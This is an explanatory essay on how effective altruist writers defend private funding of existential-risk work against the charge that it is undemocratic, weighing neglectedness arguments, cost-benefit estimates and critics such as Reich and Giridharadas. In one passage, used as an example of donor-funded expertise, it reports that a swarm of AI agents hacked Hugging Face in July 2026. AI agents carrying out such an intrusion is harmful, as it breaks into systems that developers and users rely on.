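# How effective altruist writers defend private funding of long-term risks against the charge that it is undemocratic

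## The charge against private funders and the defence in outline

Longtermist philanthropy is private giving meant to improve the long-term future, chiefly by reducing existential risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove. The money pays for research on keeping advanced AI under control, defences against engineered pandemics and work on preventing nuclear war. Much of it comes from a few very rich people. Critics say that these people make decisions on everyone's behalf, though the public did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. Their defenders, mostly writers in the effective altruism movement, reply that the risks are urgent, that governments neglect them and that private donors may act where governments do not.

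Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024) traces its roots to an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. Singer argued that a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it means getting dirty and being late for work. He saw no morally relevant difference between that child and one who will die of poverty abroad without help. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and it treats distance in time as morally irrelevant too. Its best-known exponent is William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped to found effective altruism.

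Effective altruists choose among causes partly by neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. The first funders of a problem can usually pick the cheapest and most useful work, so an extra dollar should do more good on a large problem with few funders. This is only a rule of thumb, since some problems attract little money because nobody knows how to solve them.

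The movement's best-known grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which for most of its history mainly gave away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. That sum also covers global health and farm animals, so the longtermist part is smaller. Future funding may be much larger. In a public discussion in July 2026, which the magazine Asterisk printed as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of donors connected with the AI company Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion, but warned that the figure depends on the value of two volatile companies.

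### The charge

The journalist Anand Giridharadas, in *Winners Take All* (2018), objects to the relationship that private help creates. When a society helps people through its shared democratic institutions, he argues, it does so "on behalf of all, and in a context of equality", and the recipients are also citizens who had a say in giving the help. Private help divides people into givers and takers, and only the givers decide. Giridharadas grants that elite giving saves lives, but he asks who should lead the reform of common life, elected governments that answer to the people or "wealthy elites claiming to know our best interests".

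One of his interviewees, the economist Dani Rodrik, makes a related point about the demos, the group of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. Rodrik argues that a demos exists so that its members can hold one another to account, and that people who set out to change the world as "global citizens" answer only to others like themselves.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford and the author of *Just Giving* (2018), criticises large-scale giving as an exercise of power. It directs private assets towards public influence, he said in an interview, Stanford News' *Stanford scholar addresses the problems with philanthropy* (2018), and power in a democracy deserves "not gratitude but scrutiny". He argues that American foundations escape most of the usual checks. Voters can turn out a legislator, but "no one can be unelected in a foundation", and no competitor can put a bad one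 out of business. More than 90 per cent of the country's roughly 100,000 private foundations have no website, and by default foundations last for ever.

Taxpayers also share the cost. Reich estimated that the US Treasury gave up more than $50 billion in revenue in a single year to subsidise philanthropy, and the subsidy favours the rich. If someone who pays tax at 40 per cent gives $1,000 to a soup kitchen, the government forgives $400 of tax, so the gift costs the donor $600. For someone who pays tax at 20 per cent, the same gift costs $800. The state therefore spends twice as much subsidising the richer donor's choice.

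Reich knows the movement from the inside. He told Asterisk's audience that he sat on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell when Open Philanthropy split off from it. His conclusion is fairly mild: charitable gifts can be good, and the laws that govern them should change so that private wealth supports democratic institutions. A donor could accept all the scrutiny he asks for and keep giving. Giridharadas's objection is harder for donors to meet, because disclosing a gift doesn't give other people an equal say in it.

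Giridharadas also reports a complaint about ownership from the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli, who compares the very rich to someone who buys a painting, later learns it was stolen, and should give it back. Cordelli argues that if a fortune grew out of unjust institutions, its holder has no special right to decide which good cause it serves. Showing that a donor chose well does not alone answer this complaint.

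Giridharadas writes mainly about consultants, venture capitalists and the conference circuit, and Reich about foundations and tax law. Neither book is about longtermism, but other critics have since applied the charge to it. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* argues that longtermism draws attention because of the "billionaire politics" behind it, not the strength of its case. *Democratising Risk*, a post on the movement's own forum, calls for open funding decisions and bottom-up control over how funding is distributed.

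The charge is arguably stronger against private funding of work on long-term risks than against ordinary charity. A family can refuse a mosquito net, but nobody can opt out of the consequences if a donor's attempt to make AI safe makes matters worse.

### Two kinds of objection

"Undemocratic" can mean two things, which Cullen O'Keefe separates in *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy* by asking why democratic control of money might be valuable. It might be valuable in itself, because the way people reach a decision gives it moral weight. On that view, one can raise a procedural objection, that a decision is wrong because of how it was made, whatever its results. Democratic control might also be valuable because voters and their representatives tend to spend money better. An objection based on this is instrumental, and holds that a way of deciding is wrong because it tends to produce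 worse results.

Suppose a billionaire pays for a vaccine that stops a pandemic. The instrumental objection to that gift largely fails, but the procedural objection is as strong as before, because evidence about results can settle only the instrumental one.

The critics make both procedural and instrumental objections. Giridharadas's passage about givers and takers is procedural. His further claim, that elites who take charge of social change steer it away from anything that might threaten them, is instrumental, and evidence could show it to be false. Reich's remark that nobody can unelect a foundation supports both objections, since elections express citizens' equal standing and also remove people who govern badly. O'Keefe sets the instrumental question aside as empirical and argues only about procedure, so even if his reply succeeds completely, it leaves open whether donors spend well.

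### The defence as five premises

No single text makes the whole case for longtermist philanthropy against these objections, so the five-premise version below is reconstructed from several writers.

1. The risks are grave: they threaten human survival or the whole of humanity's future.
2. Governments and markets neglect them for structural reasons, so the neglect will not simply correct itself.
3. Delay is costly.
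4. Private money can reduce the risks.
5. No democratic claim is strong enough to forbid people to spend their money this way.

The first four premises amount to a claim that the spending does good and that nobody else will do it in time, which answers the instrumental objection. Without the third, a critic could tell donors to persuade the voters first and spend afterwards. Someone who holds the procedural objection could accept all four and still object, so the argument needs the fifth. The fifth premise is only that donors may act, not that they have public authority or that the tax system should go on subsidising them.

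The earliest text used in this reconstruction, Scott Alexander's *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019), defends the fifth premise. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published it that July in answer to a run of magazine articles that included an interview with Reich. One of its eleven points addresses Reich's complaint that there is "no way to vote out the Gateses". In another, Alexander says he expects billionaires to buy more yachts if giving earns them more abuse than yachts do. He had heard years of criticism of Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million gift to schools in Newark and none of Zuckerberg's $59 million mansion at Lake Tahoe.

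Alexander also tested Reich's suggestion that people thank donors when they should scrutinize them. He counted the positive and negative tweets among about 25 prominent ones on each of three large donations. For Zuckerberg's gift, 19 were negative and 2 positive; for Bill Gates's work on malaria, 15 were positive and 6 negative. This small hand count shows only that donors are not automatically praised. Hostile tweets are also a poor substitute for the scrutiny Reich has in mind, which means knowing what a foundation does and being able to change the rules it works under.

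O'Keefe's essay, a supplement to Alexander's, argues that the procedural objection fails in most cases. In February 2020 Alexander parodied *Just Giving* in *Book Review* (2020), which puts authors in the place of philanthropists and calls scholarly books like Reich's "an unaccountable, nontransparent, and perpetual exercise of power". Its serious point is that if nearly everything people do exercises power of some kind, critics need to explain why they single out giving. But the parody only works if publishing a book and making a $100 million grant exercise the same sort of power, which Reich would deny. John Halstead, who had written a doctoral thesis on the justification of democracy, added a reply from political philosophy on the movement's forum. He relies on a principle he calls High Stakes Instrumentalism, which favours undemocratic procedures when they avoid very grave errors that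 democratic ones do not.

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (August 2022) states the first three premises most fully. The Philanthropist's *William MacAskill’s latest book is an argument for long-life philanthropy* (2023) reports that he puts the risk of civilisation ending this century at about 1 per cent, a level of risk he considers far too high. The second premise comes from his observation that future people have no vote or voice in today's decisions. The third comes from his claim that the present is an "age of plasticity", after which values and technologies may become impossible to change.

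The Philanthropist's review mentions no argument about donors and democracy in the book's last chapter, "What To Do", where one would most naturally belong. By its account, the chapter advises taking precautions that are good across many possible futures, keeping options open and learning more. MacAskill's *How To Do The Most Good*, an essay adapted from the book, covers donations, voting, activism and careers but has the same gap. The donor in the essay is an American on the median income who gives away a tenth of it, around $3,000 a year, and the essay does not discuss what would entitle someone to give a million times as much. Yet MacAskill recommends donations partly because they can affect policy and bring about far-reaching political change. Seeking such change with $3,000 is ordinary civic life, but doing so with $3 billion is what Reich means by an exercise of power. The Philanthropist's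 reviewer, who is largely sympathetic, makes a related objection that effective altruists treat donors as the decision-makers and pass over organisations rooted in the communities concerned.

For the fourth premise, the main text is Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, published in 2023, a year after the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange disgraced Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors. Alexander defends the movement by citing its achievements. The strongest is about 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria. He starts from the 185,000 deaths that the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, says it has prevented. He adds a rough estimate for a second charity, Malaria Consortium, based on donations to it and GiveWell's figure of $5,000 per death prevented, and rounds the total. The achievements he lists on existential risk include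 a new research field, commitments from AI companies, and tens of millions of dollars for pandemic preparedness in the years before COVID. These are evidence of activity and influence, but Alexander does not estimate how much any of them lowered the chance of catastrophe.

Alexander also does not argue about democratic legitimacy. Among the achievements he lists is influence over AI legislation so great that Politico accused effective altruists of having taken over Washington. Giridharadas could have used that influence as evidence for his charge. Alexander comes closest to considering the public's view when he cites a poll in which 70 per cent of US voters wanted reducing extinction risk from AI to be a global priority, but he presents the result as a public relations victory rather than as a form of consent.

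A newer case illustrates the fourth premise more concretely. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that one of the two main outside groups OpenAI brought in was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and still finances. Private donors had paid for expertise before an emergency required it, but they had also decided years earlier, without consulting anyone, which experts would be available.

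Berger restated the defence most recently, in his July 2026 exchange with Reich. He argues that markets and American elections structurally neglect many of those whom donors ought to help, and would do so even if the elections worked ideally. His examples are poor people abroad who need a malaria vaccine, farm animals, and people who would move to a city if it built more housing. Alexander's case against handing donors' money to the government likewise relies on the examples of bail reform, farm animals and refugees. The writers who argued most directly about democracy thus drew their main examples from people and animals that already exist, while MacAskill extends the claim of neglect to people who do not exist yet.

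## Why the defenders say these risks are neglected

MacAskill attributes the neglect to incentives. In the first chapter of *What We Owe the Future*, he writes that future people cannot vote, lobby or run for office, so politicians gain little by serving them. They cannot trade with anyone alive today, so markets barely reflect their interests, and they cannot march or write to a newspaper. He calls them "utterly disenfranchised". If humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, and the population stays at its present size, about 80 trillion of them are still to come, or ten thousand for each person now living. He sees longtermism as an extension of the campaigns for civil rights and women's suffrage, with the living acting as trustees for future people.

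Berger makes a similar argument about people who are already alive. Those who would benefit from a malaria vaccine, he told Asterisk's audience, have no representative in Congress they could ask to favour malaria over cancer in American medical research, and they have too little money to influence what drug companies develop. But malaria patients have governments of their own, and they can tell a donor whether a vaccine helped. Future people can't, which strengthens the claim that nobody represents them but also makes it harder to check a donor's idea of what they need.

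Future people's lack of a vote explains why governments might ignore most of what is at stake in human extinction, but not why they would spend too little on keeping their own citizens alive. A pandemic that ended humanity would kill every living voter, so voters should want protection. One reason for the neglect may be that nobody has seen such a catastrophe. Another is that protection benefits every country, so each can leave the others to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, imagine a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious assumptions, it would cost the United States more than it is worth to Americans, but a coalition of countries that split the cost would gain.

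### Why neglect should make money go further

The rule of thumb that early money does the most good also has a mathematical form. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) predicts that in fields with many different one-off problems, such as research or lobbying, benefits grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. For example, if people solve the cheapest problems first, and a field has as many problems costing $1 million to $10 million as problems costing $10 million to $100 million, each tenfold increase in spending solves roughly the same number of new problems. Cotton-Barratt cites data on drug approvals and the history of research as evidence.

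If the benefit of spending on a problem is k × log(S), where S is total spending and k reflects the problem's importance and tractability, then one more dollar is worth k ÷ S. In a footnote to *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, Alexander puts all private funding for nuclear strategy at $40 million. An extra $1 million would do about 250 times as much good there as in an imaginary field that is equally important and tractable but already receives $10 billion, because $10 billion is 250 times $40 million. Doubling either budget would bring the same benefit, but it would cost $40 million for nuclear strategy and $10 billion for the other field.

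How neglected a cause seems depends heavily on whose money you count. If governments were already spending $4 billion on the same kind of nuclear work, the advantage would shrink from 250 times to about two and a half. *Everything is neglected*, a post on the movement's forum, argues that most ways of calling a cause neglected don't help donors, who should compare it with the other places they might realistically give.

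Low spending is also weak evidence of a good opportunity unless one knows the reason for it. If all funders were well informed and wanted the same things, they would move money to wherever it did the most good until an extra dollar would do the same amount of good in every cause they supported. A cause with no money would then be one they had examined and rejected. The structural argument helps the defenders by offering another explanation for low spending, that politicians and companies ignore future people because those people have no votes or money, however easy it would be to help them.

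Neglected risks may still be hard to reduce. Reich told Asterisk's audience that evidence-based bets on events 300 years away are largely guesswork. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives a general reason to worry less about tractability. If doubling the resources for an ordinary problem solves a tenth of it, the same progress on a problem ten times less tractable would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. MacAskill thinks problems that look at all tractable usually differ in tractability by at most about a hundredfold. But a hundredfold difference would cancel most of a 250-fold advantage from neglect.

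MacAskill also recalls that a decade earlier he thought work on AI takeover was close to hopeless, and there was almost nowhere to donate outside two small institutes. By 2025 he could count dozens of good organisations. Money can evidently build a field, though the number of organisations is a poor guide to how far the danger has fallen. Early money may also do less than the formula implies. Feng, writing on the forum, accepts neglect as a guide where returns diminish, as they often do with bed nets, but a new research field may achieve very little until it has enough people to check one another's work.

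Voters may also have considered a risk and preferred to spend the money on hospitals. The budget would look the same if they had never heard of the risk. If they did decide against paying, a donor who funds the work is paying for something the public declined to fund, and the critics' complaint applies fully.

### Alexander's comparison with government spending

In *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy*, Alexander argues that donors choose better causes than governments do. He gives the example of Moskovitz and Tuna's donation to the Bronx Freedom Fund, a bail charity. The charity found that 92 per cent of suspects without help with bail pleaded guilty, while more than half of those who could afford to wait for trial would have all charges dropped. If the couple had paid the money in tax, Alexander says, it would have been added to the $100 billion a year that the government already spends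 on locking people up. He makes a similar argument about farm animals, since the government spends $20 billion a year subsidising factory farming.

In these cases, elected governments pay for what the donor opposes, so "neglect" doesn't describe them well. The public did decide one of them, when California voters passed a ballot measure against the tight confinement of farm animals that Moskovitz and Tuna had helped to fund.

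Alexander then considers problems that threaten Americans themselves, using climate change as his test. Federal agencies had reported $154 billion of climate spending since 1993. He calculates that the 6 per cent that went to programmes mainly about climate comes to about $369 million a year over 25 years. The foundation of William Hewlett, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, had pledged $600 million in 2017. Alexander concludes that "one gift by one guy" was almost twice what the federal government spent on climate in a year.

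The comparison is between a multi-year sum and a yearly one. The Hewlett Foundation describes the $600 million as a five-year initiative, which its board approved in November 2017. That is $120 million a year, about a third of Alexander's federal figure.

The federal figure is rough too, and Alexander had little confidence in it beyond the order of magnitude. His 6 per cent comes from GAO's *Climate Change* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors. It found that 94 per cent of the climate money reported by the six agencies it reviewed went to programmes that touch on climate change but aren't dedicated to it, such as nuclear energy research. Alexander applies the remaining 6 per cent to every agency for 25 years. He also averages over a period of rapid growth, from about $2.4 billion in 1993 to $13.2 billion in 2017, according to Government Executive's *GAO Maps Out Agency Spending on Climate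 Change* (2018). Six per cent of the 2017 total is about $790 million, more than six times Hewlett's yearly spending. His estimate also excludes nuclear programmes that may cut emissions even if that isn't their main purpose.

It is still striking that one foundation could spend between 15 and 33 per cent as much as the federal government's dedicated climate programmes, but the comparison doesn't support Alexander's claim that the government "doesn't care at all" about such problems. Climate change is also an odd test for longtermist philanthropy, because MacAskill uses clean energy as the benchmark for other work and says that AI and engineered pandemics are often far more neglected.

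Alexander's figures on global health support his case better. He calculates that about 25 per cent of billionaires' giving goes to health and development in poor countries, compared with roughly 0.9 per cent of the federal budget. An average dollar from a billionaire's foundation is therefore much more likely to reach a very poor person than an average federal dollar. But 0.9 per cent of a budget of more than $4 trillion is over $36 billion, so the government may still be one of the largest funders of such causes.

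### The lives that critics overlooked

By 2023 Alexander was writing about neglect by the public and the press. *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* estimates that the movement's charities save about 50,000 lives a year. Ending gun deaths, AIDS and melanoma in the United States and preventing an attack on the scale of September 11 would together save about 44,000. He complains that commentators spent the year on Bankman-Fried and the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive, and hardly noticed the 200,000 lives he credits the movement with saving.

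He also links malaria to AI, observing that the few people who care about neglected tropical diseases are largely the same people who care about the next pandemic or superintelligence, because both concerns come from trying to work out logically which causes matter most. If that reasoning helped save 200,000 people whom others had neglected, it deserves consideration when it identifies a danger that nobody else is preparing for.

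That is a reason to listen, but the two kinds of work differ in how people discover their mistakes. Berger told Asterisk's audience that GiveWell had used household health surveys to measure what its bed nets achieved, and that much of philanthropy has "painfully weak feedback loops". No survey can show whether a grant prevented an extinction, so even careful reasoning about these risks can go far wrong without being corrected.

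A commenter called elifland raised a harder objection under a copy of *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* on the movement's forum. Many of the movement's leaders think AI is the most important cause, so the commenter judged the essay by their standards. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, saving 200,000 people is worth about as much as lowering the risk of human extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. If future people count too, an even smaller reduction would be worth as much. A very small effect of the AI work, good or bad, could therefore outweigh all of the movement's work on malaria.

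The commenter elifland was also unsure that the effect was good. Alexander's list of successes includes help in founding Anthropic and a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers, which he calls the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. AI safety researchers disagree about both because each may have sped up the technology they fear. elifland thought effective altruism had probably done more good than harm, but that Alexander had not shown it. This matters for the argument from neglect because if $1 million of good work has 250 times as much effect in a small field, $1 million of harmful work may too.

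Ben West, another commenter on *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, answered that Alexander was arguing from the assumptions of critics such as the journalist Ezra Klein, and that arguments about tiny changes in extinction risk would not have persuaded them. This is a fair defence of the essay as persuasion, but it implies that the essay does not try to prove the longtermist part of the case.

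Alexander withdrew one sentence, in which he said he was not sure the movement's failures, chiefly its alliance with Bankman-Fried, cancelled out the good of saving even one life. In *Mistakes*, the list of errors on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he called this an unfair exaggeration because the fraud destroyed $5 billion to $10 billion and also damaged trust. At the value American agencies assign to a life, about $10 million, $5 billion is worth 500 lives. At GiveWell's $5,000 per death prevented, it could have saved a million. The correction does not address the objection about AI.

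### What governments' own rules imply

Shulman and Thornley set longtermism aside and ask what the American government would spend if it treated catastrophes as it treats road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They derive a combined risk of at least 17 per cent over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade, from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. This gives an American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

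They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and estimate the benefit in four steps:

1. The package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives on average.
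3. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life, a figure based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, is $7 million. The lives are then worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even on these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If they also use the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved among Americans would go to people who are already alive.

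The first step is the weak point because it rests on judgement rather than measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand. That is a reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points, and on their cautious assumptions the package would break even at about 0.06. Their case on pandemics is stronger. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. They acknowledge that their AI figures are the most speculative, but AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the decade's spending.

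If Shulman and Thornley are right, the government is failing by a standard it already applies to roads and pollution. This helps the defenders, because critics cannot then dismiss the neglect as a concern only for people with unusual views about the distant future. But the obvious remedy is public spending. The package could cost up to $40 billion a year, while Coefficient Giving directed a little over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Donors can pay for research and campaigns to make governments act, but they cannot replace public spending.

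Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to campaign for this policy and accept its limits. They argue that no democracy would keep a policy that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral disaster, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. They make an exception for what they call pure longtermist goods, which do little for anyone alive now. One example is a refuge where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. They say governments should fund such goods only as far as citizens are willing to pay. MacAskill's explanation of neglect fits refuges very well, since almost all the beneficiaries are unborn. But refuges are also what living voters have least reason to want, so a donor who pays for one can't claim to be correcting a mistake about the voters' own interests.

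### AI safety in late 2026

A risk can also stop being neglected. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill still called near-term existential risk "extremely neglected" in August 2025, but he added that work on AI safety and biological risks had attracted much more attention and investment in the previous few years. He expected the trend to continue because most people do not want to die. He estimated that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to reduce their risk of all dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and he expected some of this hidden demand to lead to action as the dangers became clearer. That expectation is in tension with the premise that the neglect will not correct itself. MacAskill now argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is perhaps 10 to 100 times more neglected than ensuring survival.

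Spending on AI safety is hard to total, partly because AI companies' work to make their products reliable overlaps with work to prevent catastrophe. Public funding started very low. The National Science Foundation's grants for AI safety research came to $20 million in 2023. Shulman and Thornley welcomed these grants as a promising step, but their own package allows up to $10 billion for AI over a decade, or up to $1 billion a year, which is fifty times the 2023 amount.

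Reich told Asterisk's audience that AI safety "may already have a great deal of money", and Berger expected private funding to grow by historically large amounts as AI fortunes reach charities. If returns are logarithmic, a tenfold rise in funding cuts the value of the next dollar to a tenth. Berger concluded that donors with money now should spend it faster, since fewer cheap, useful projects may still need funding later. Even with more money, the risks may be no less neglected, because the danger may have grown along with the budgets.

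Politicians have noticed the risks of AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress for regulating the most advanced models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. So it is no longer plausible that elected politicians ignore the risk because the people most affected cannot vote. But none of the proposals had become law by early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it.

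## Whether private giving needs public consent

The fact that a cause is neglected is a reason to think a gift to it would do good, but it doesn't settle whether the donor may give without asking the people affected. In *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy*, O'Keefe gives three reasons why donors don't need to ask, and readers disputed all three in the comments.

### Gifts and luxuries

Reich says large gifts deserve scrutiny because they are an exercise of power. O'Keefe answers that all spending is an exercise of power. When he spends $10 on a book instead of giving it to GiveWell, he directs money to one end and away from others, and nobody thinks voters should approve the purchase. He sees no reason to scrutinize a gift more than a luxury that costs the same, and he worries that the extra scrutiny discourages generosity.

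One commenter argued that a donor who designs private schools to replace public ones makes policy for families who had no say in it, while selfish spending may waste money but doesn't govern anyone. O'Keefe replied that he sees no meaningful difference between acting and failing to act, so a billionaire who declines to fund vaccines affects as many lives as one who funds them.

If that is right, though, the public has a stake in the billionaire's yacht as well as the vaccines, and a critic could accept the conclusion and argue for taxing both. The law also already regulates some private spending because it gives the spender power over other people. Competition authorities can stop a billionaire from buying a rival company, and many lobbyists have to register, however good their clients' motives. By that test, O'Keefe is right that charity as such needs no special permission, but a grant meant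 to shape AI law looks more like lobbying than like buying a book.

### Consent through the tax code

O'Keefe's second argument is that the public has already consented to private giving. Elected legislatures allow philanthropy and reward it with tax deductions. A critic who thinks the deductions are unwise is objecting to a democratic decision. If the critic says the legislature's procedure was flawed, O'Keefe asks why anyone would want the same legislature to spend the donors' money.

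The argument came up in the comments on Freeman's *Effective altruism's billionaires aren't taxed enough. But they're trying* (2022), a post on the movement's forum. Guy Raveh objected to letting people "entirely circumvent any democratic process" when they decide what happens to their tax money. Another commenter answered that people don't circumvent a government by using an exemption it chose to offer. Raveh conceded the point and objected instead that letting billionaires spend the money without oversight would be a bad democratic decision.

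He may have conceded too much. If a city council voted to let the town's richest resident set the school curriculum, the vote would be democratic, but the curriculum would not be under democratic control. In *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (2020), the political theorist Theodore Lechterman explains what is wrong with such arrangements. He draws on a view of freedom on which people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. On this view, slaves are unfree even if a kind owner leaves them alone. Lechterman thinks aid can create a milder dependence of this kind, because donors decide which resources arrive and for how long, and can withdraw them when new research favours another charity. Recipients remain dependent in this way even when a statute permits the gift.

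Congress could still repeal the deduction, a remedy no slave had, but how reassuring that is depends on who influences Congress. Matthews (2022), in *If you're such an effective altruist, how come you're so rich?*, a Vox article, points out that Moskovitz and Tuna give heavily to Democrats who want to raise taxes on people like them. That is to their credit, but Tuna was also the seventh-biggest donor to outside spending groups in the 2020 elections, so the couple had an unusually large influence on Congress, which is supposed to check them.

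### Whose votes would count

O'Keefe then asks which public the critics mean. He imagines letting Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates and Warren Buffett decide where his donations go. Nobody would call that decision democratic, because the three are too few and too unlike everyone else. But American voters are also a small and rich part of humanity, and only about 1.2 per cent of their government's spending goes to foreign aid. O'Keefe concludes that Congress is more democratic than the three billionaires only in degree. He adds that if the size of the electorate were what mattered, critics ought to want the money sent to India, which has the largest.

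The difference between how democratic government spending and private giving are can be enormous, even if it is only one of degree. One commenter under Freeman's post, who would rather have billionaires spend the money, noted that 95 per cent of the world's people have no vote in American elections. The same commenter first described the government's spending as only a bit more democratic than billionaires' spending, then corrected this to "much more democratic". Donors also do not represent people merely because American elections exclude them, since a farmer in Kenya, for example, has no vote at Coefficient Giving either.

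O'Keefe answers that the best philanthropists give everyone's interests equal weight "in a democratic spirit". Having one's interests counted is different from having a say, but he doesn't think the difference matters in itself. He told a commenter that feedback from a community has moral weight only as a guide to what works, and that communities sometimes neglect their own minorities. Someone who values democratic procedure for its own sake will reject the claim about feedback, and his point about minorities doesn't establish it.

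O'Keefe's point about the electorate is strongest for future people, because neither Congress nor a foundation can consult them. It is weakest for living Americans, who can vote for their own protection.

In *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy*, Alexander treats opinion polls as evidence of public consent. He cites approval ratings of 19 per cent for Congress and 76 per cent for Gates, and asks why it would be democratic to move money from a man the public likes to a body it loathes. But Zuckerberg's rating was 24 per cent, and no rating would have obliged him to stop giving, whereas voters can replace representatives they turn against.

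### The value of many funders

Alexander's better argument is that independent funders protect a society against its government's mistakes. After President Bush restricted federal money for stem cell research in 2001, scientists began leaving the country or the field. Billionaires filled part of the gap. Eli Broad gave $25 million, and Pierre Omidyar sponsored a ballot initiative in California to replace the federal money with state funds. Reich largely agrees, and his own case for foundations includes their ability to decentralise decisions about public goods.

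This protection requires many funders with different views, which longtermist philanthropy has lacked. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* named Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz as two principal donors to the wider movement. Bankman-Fried had pledged $160 million through his FTX Future Fund, and Moskovitz had given more than $440 million through Open Philanthropy. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such donors' views about what is worth funding have a sizable influence on what gets funded. A researcher rejected by both had few comparable places to apply. The new AI fortunes may bring more varied views, since Berger expects their owners to defer to organisations like his well under half the time.

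### Why total size is the wrong measure

Alexander also thinks billionaires give too little to threaten anyone. In 2019 he estimated that they gave about $10 billion a year, while the federal budget was $4 trillion, 400 times as much. California's high-speed railway was $40 billion over budget, four times his estimate of billionaires' annual giving.

Berger told Asterisk's audience in July 2026 that it was "not a crazy assumption" that the new donors with AI fortunes would spend about a tenth of their $400 billion each year. That would be $40 billion, or about 1/175 of annual federal spending, which is about $7 trillion. The $40 billion doesn't include giving by other billionaires.

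The estimate is very uncertain. Over half the wealth is the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, which Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), the essay that prompted the discussion, values at about $220 billion. According to the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), Ransohoff estimates the new giving at $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Reich thinks it could be much lower, because even the wealthy have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 per cent of their wealth a year. At that rate, $400 billion would produce at most $6 billion a year.

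But even an accurate total would be a poor measure of a donor's power. Most of the federal budget pays for things like pensions, health care and defence, and none of that offsets a donor's influence over research on nuclear strategy. A donor who added $10 million to that field's $40 million of private funding would supply a fifth of the new total, while the same gift to a field that already had $10 billion would supply about 0.1 per cent.

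The logarithmic formula implies that an extra dollar does more good in a neglected field because the field has little other funding. For the same reason, the donor has more say over whom the field employs and what they study. Effective altruists who look for neglected causes are therefore also looking, intentionally or not, for places where their money gives them the most power.

Alexander's 2023 list of the movement's achievements, in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, includes examples of what this power can obtain. He says effective altruists probably helped the Biden administration pass its AI safety measures, and that they helped the British government create its Frontier AI Taskforce. He also says they won two seats on OpenAI's board and held "majority control of OpenAI for one wild weekend". Open Philanthropy got one of the seats by supporting OpenAI when it was still a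 nonprofit, and that seat later went to Helen Toner. Alexander wasn't sure how Tasha McCauley got the other.

Only some of these gains have lasted. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The British taskforce became a permanent government body, now called the AI Security Institute. Toner and McCauley had already left OpenAI's board when Alexander published his list, and he could identify only doubtful allies on the three-member provisional board that took over.

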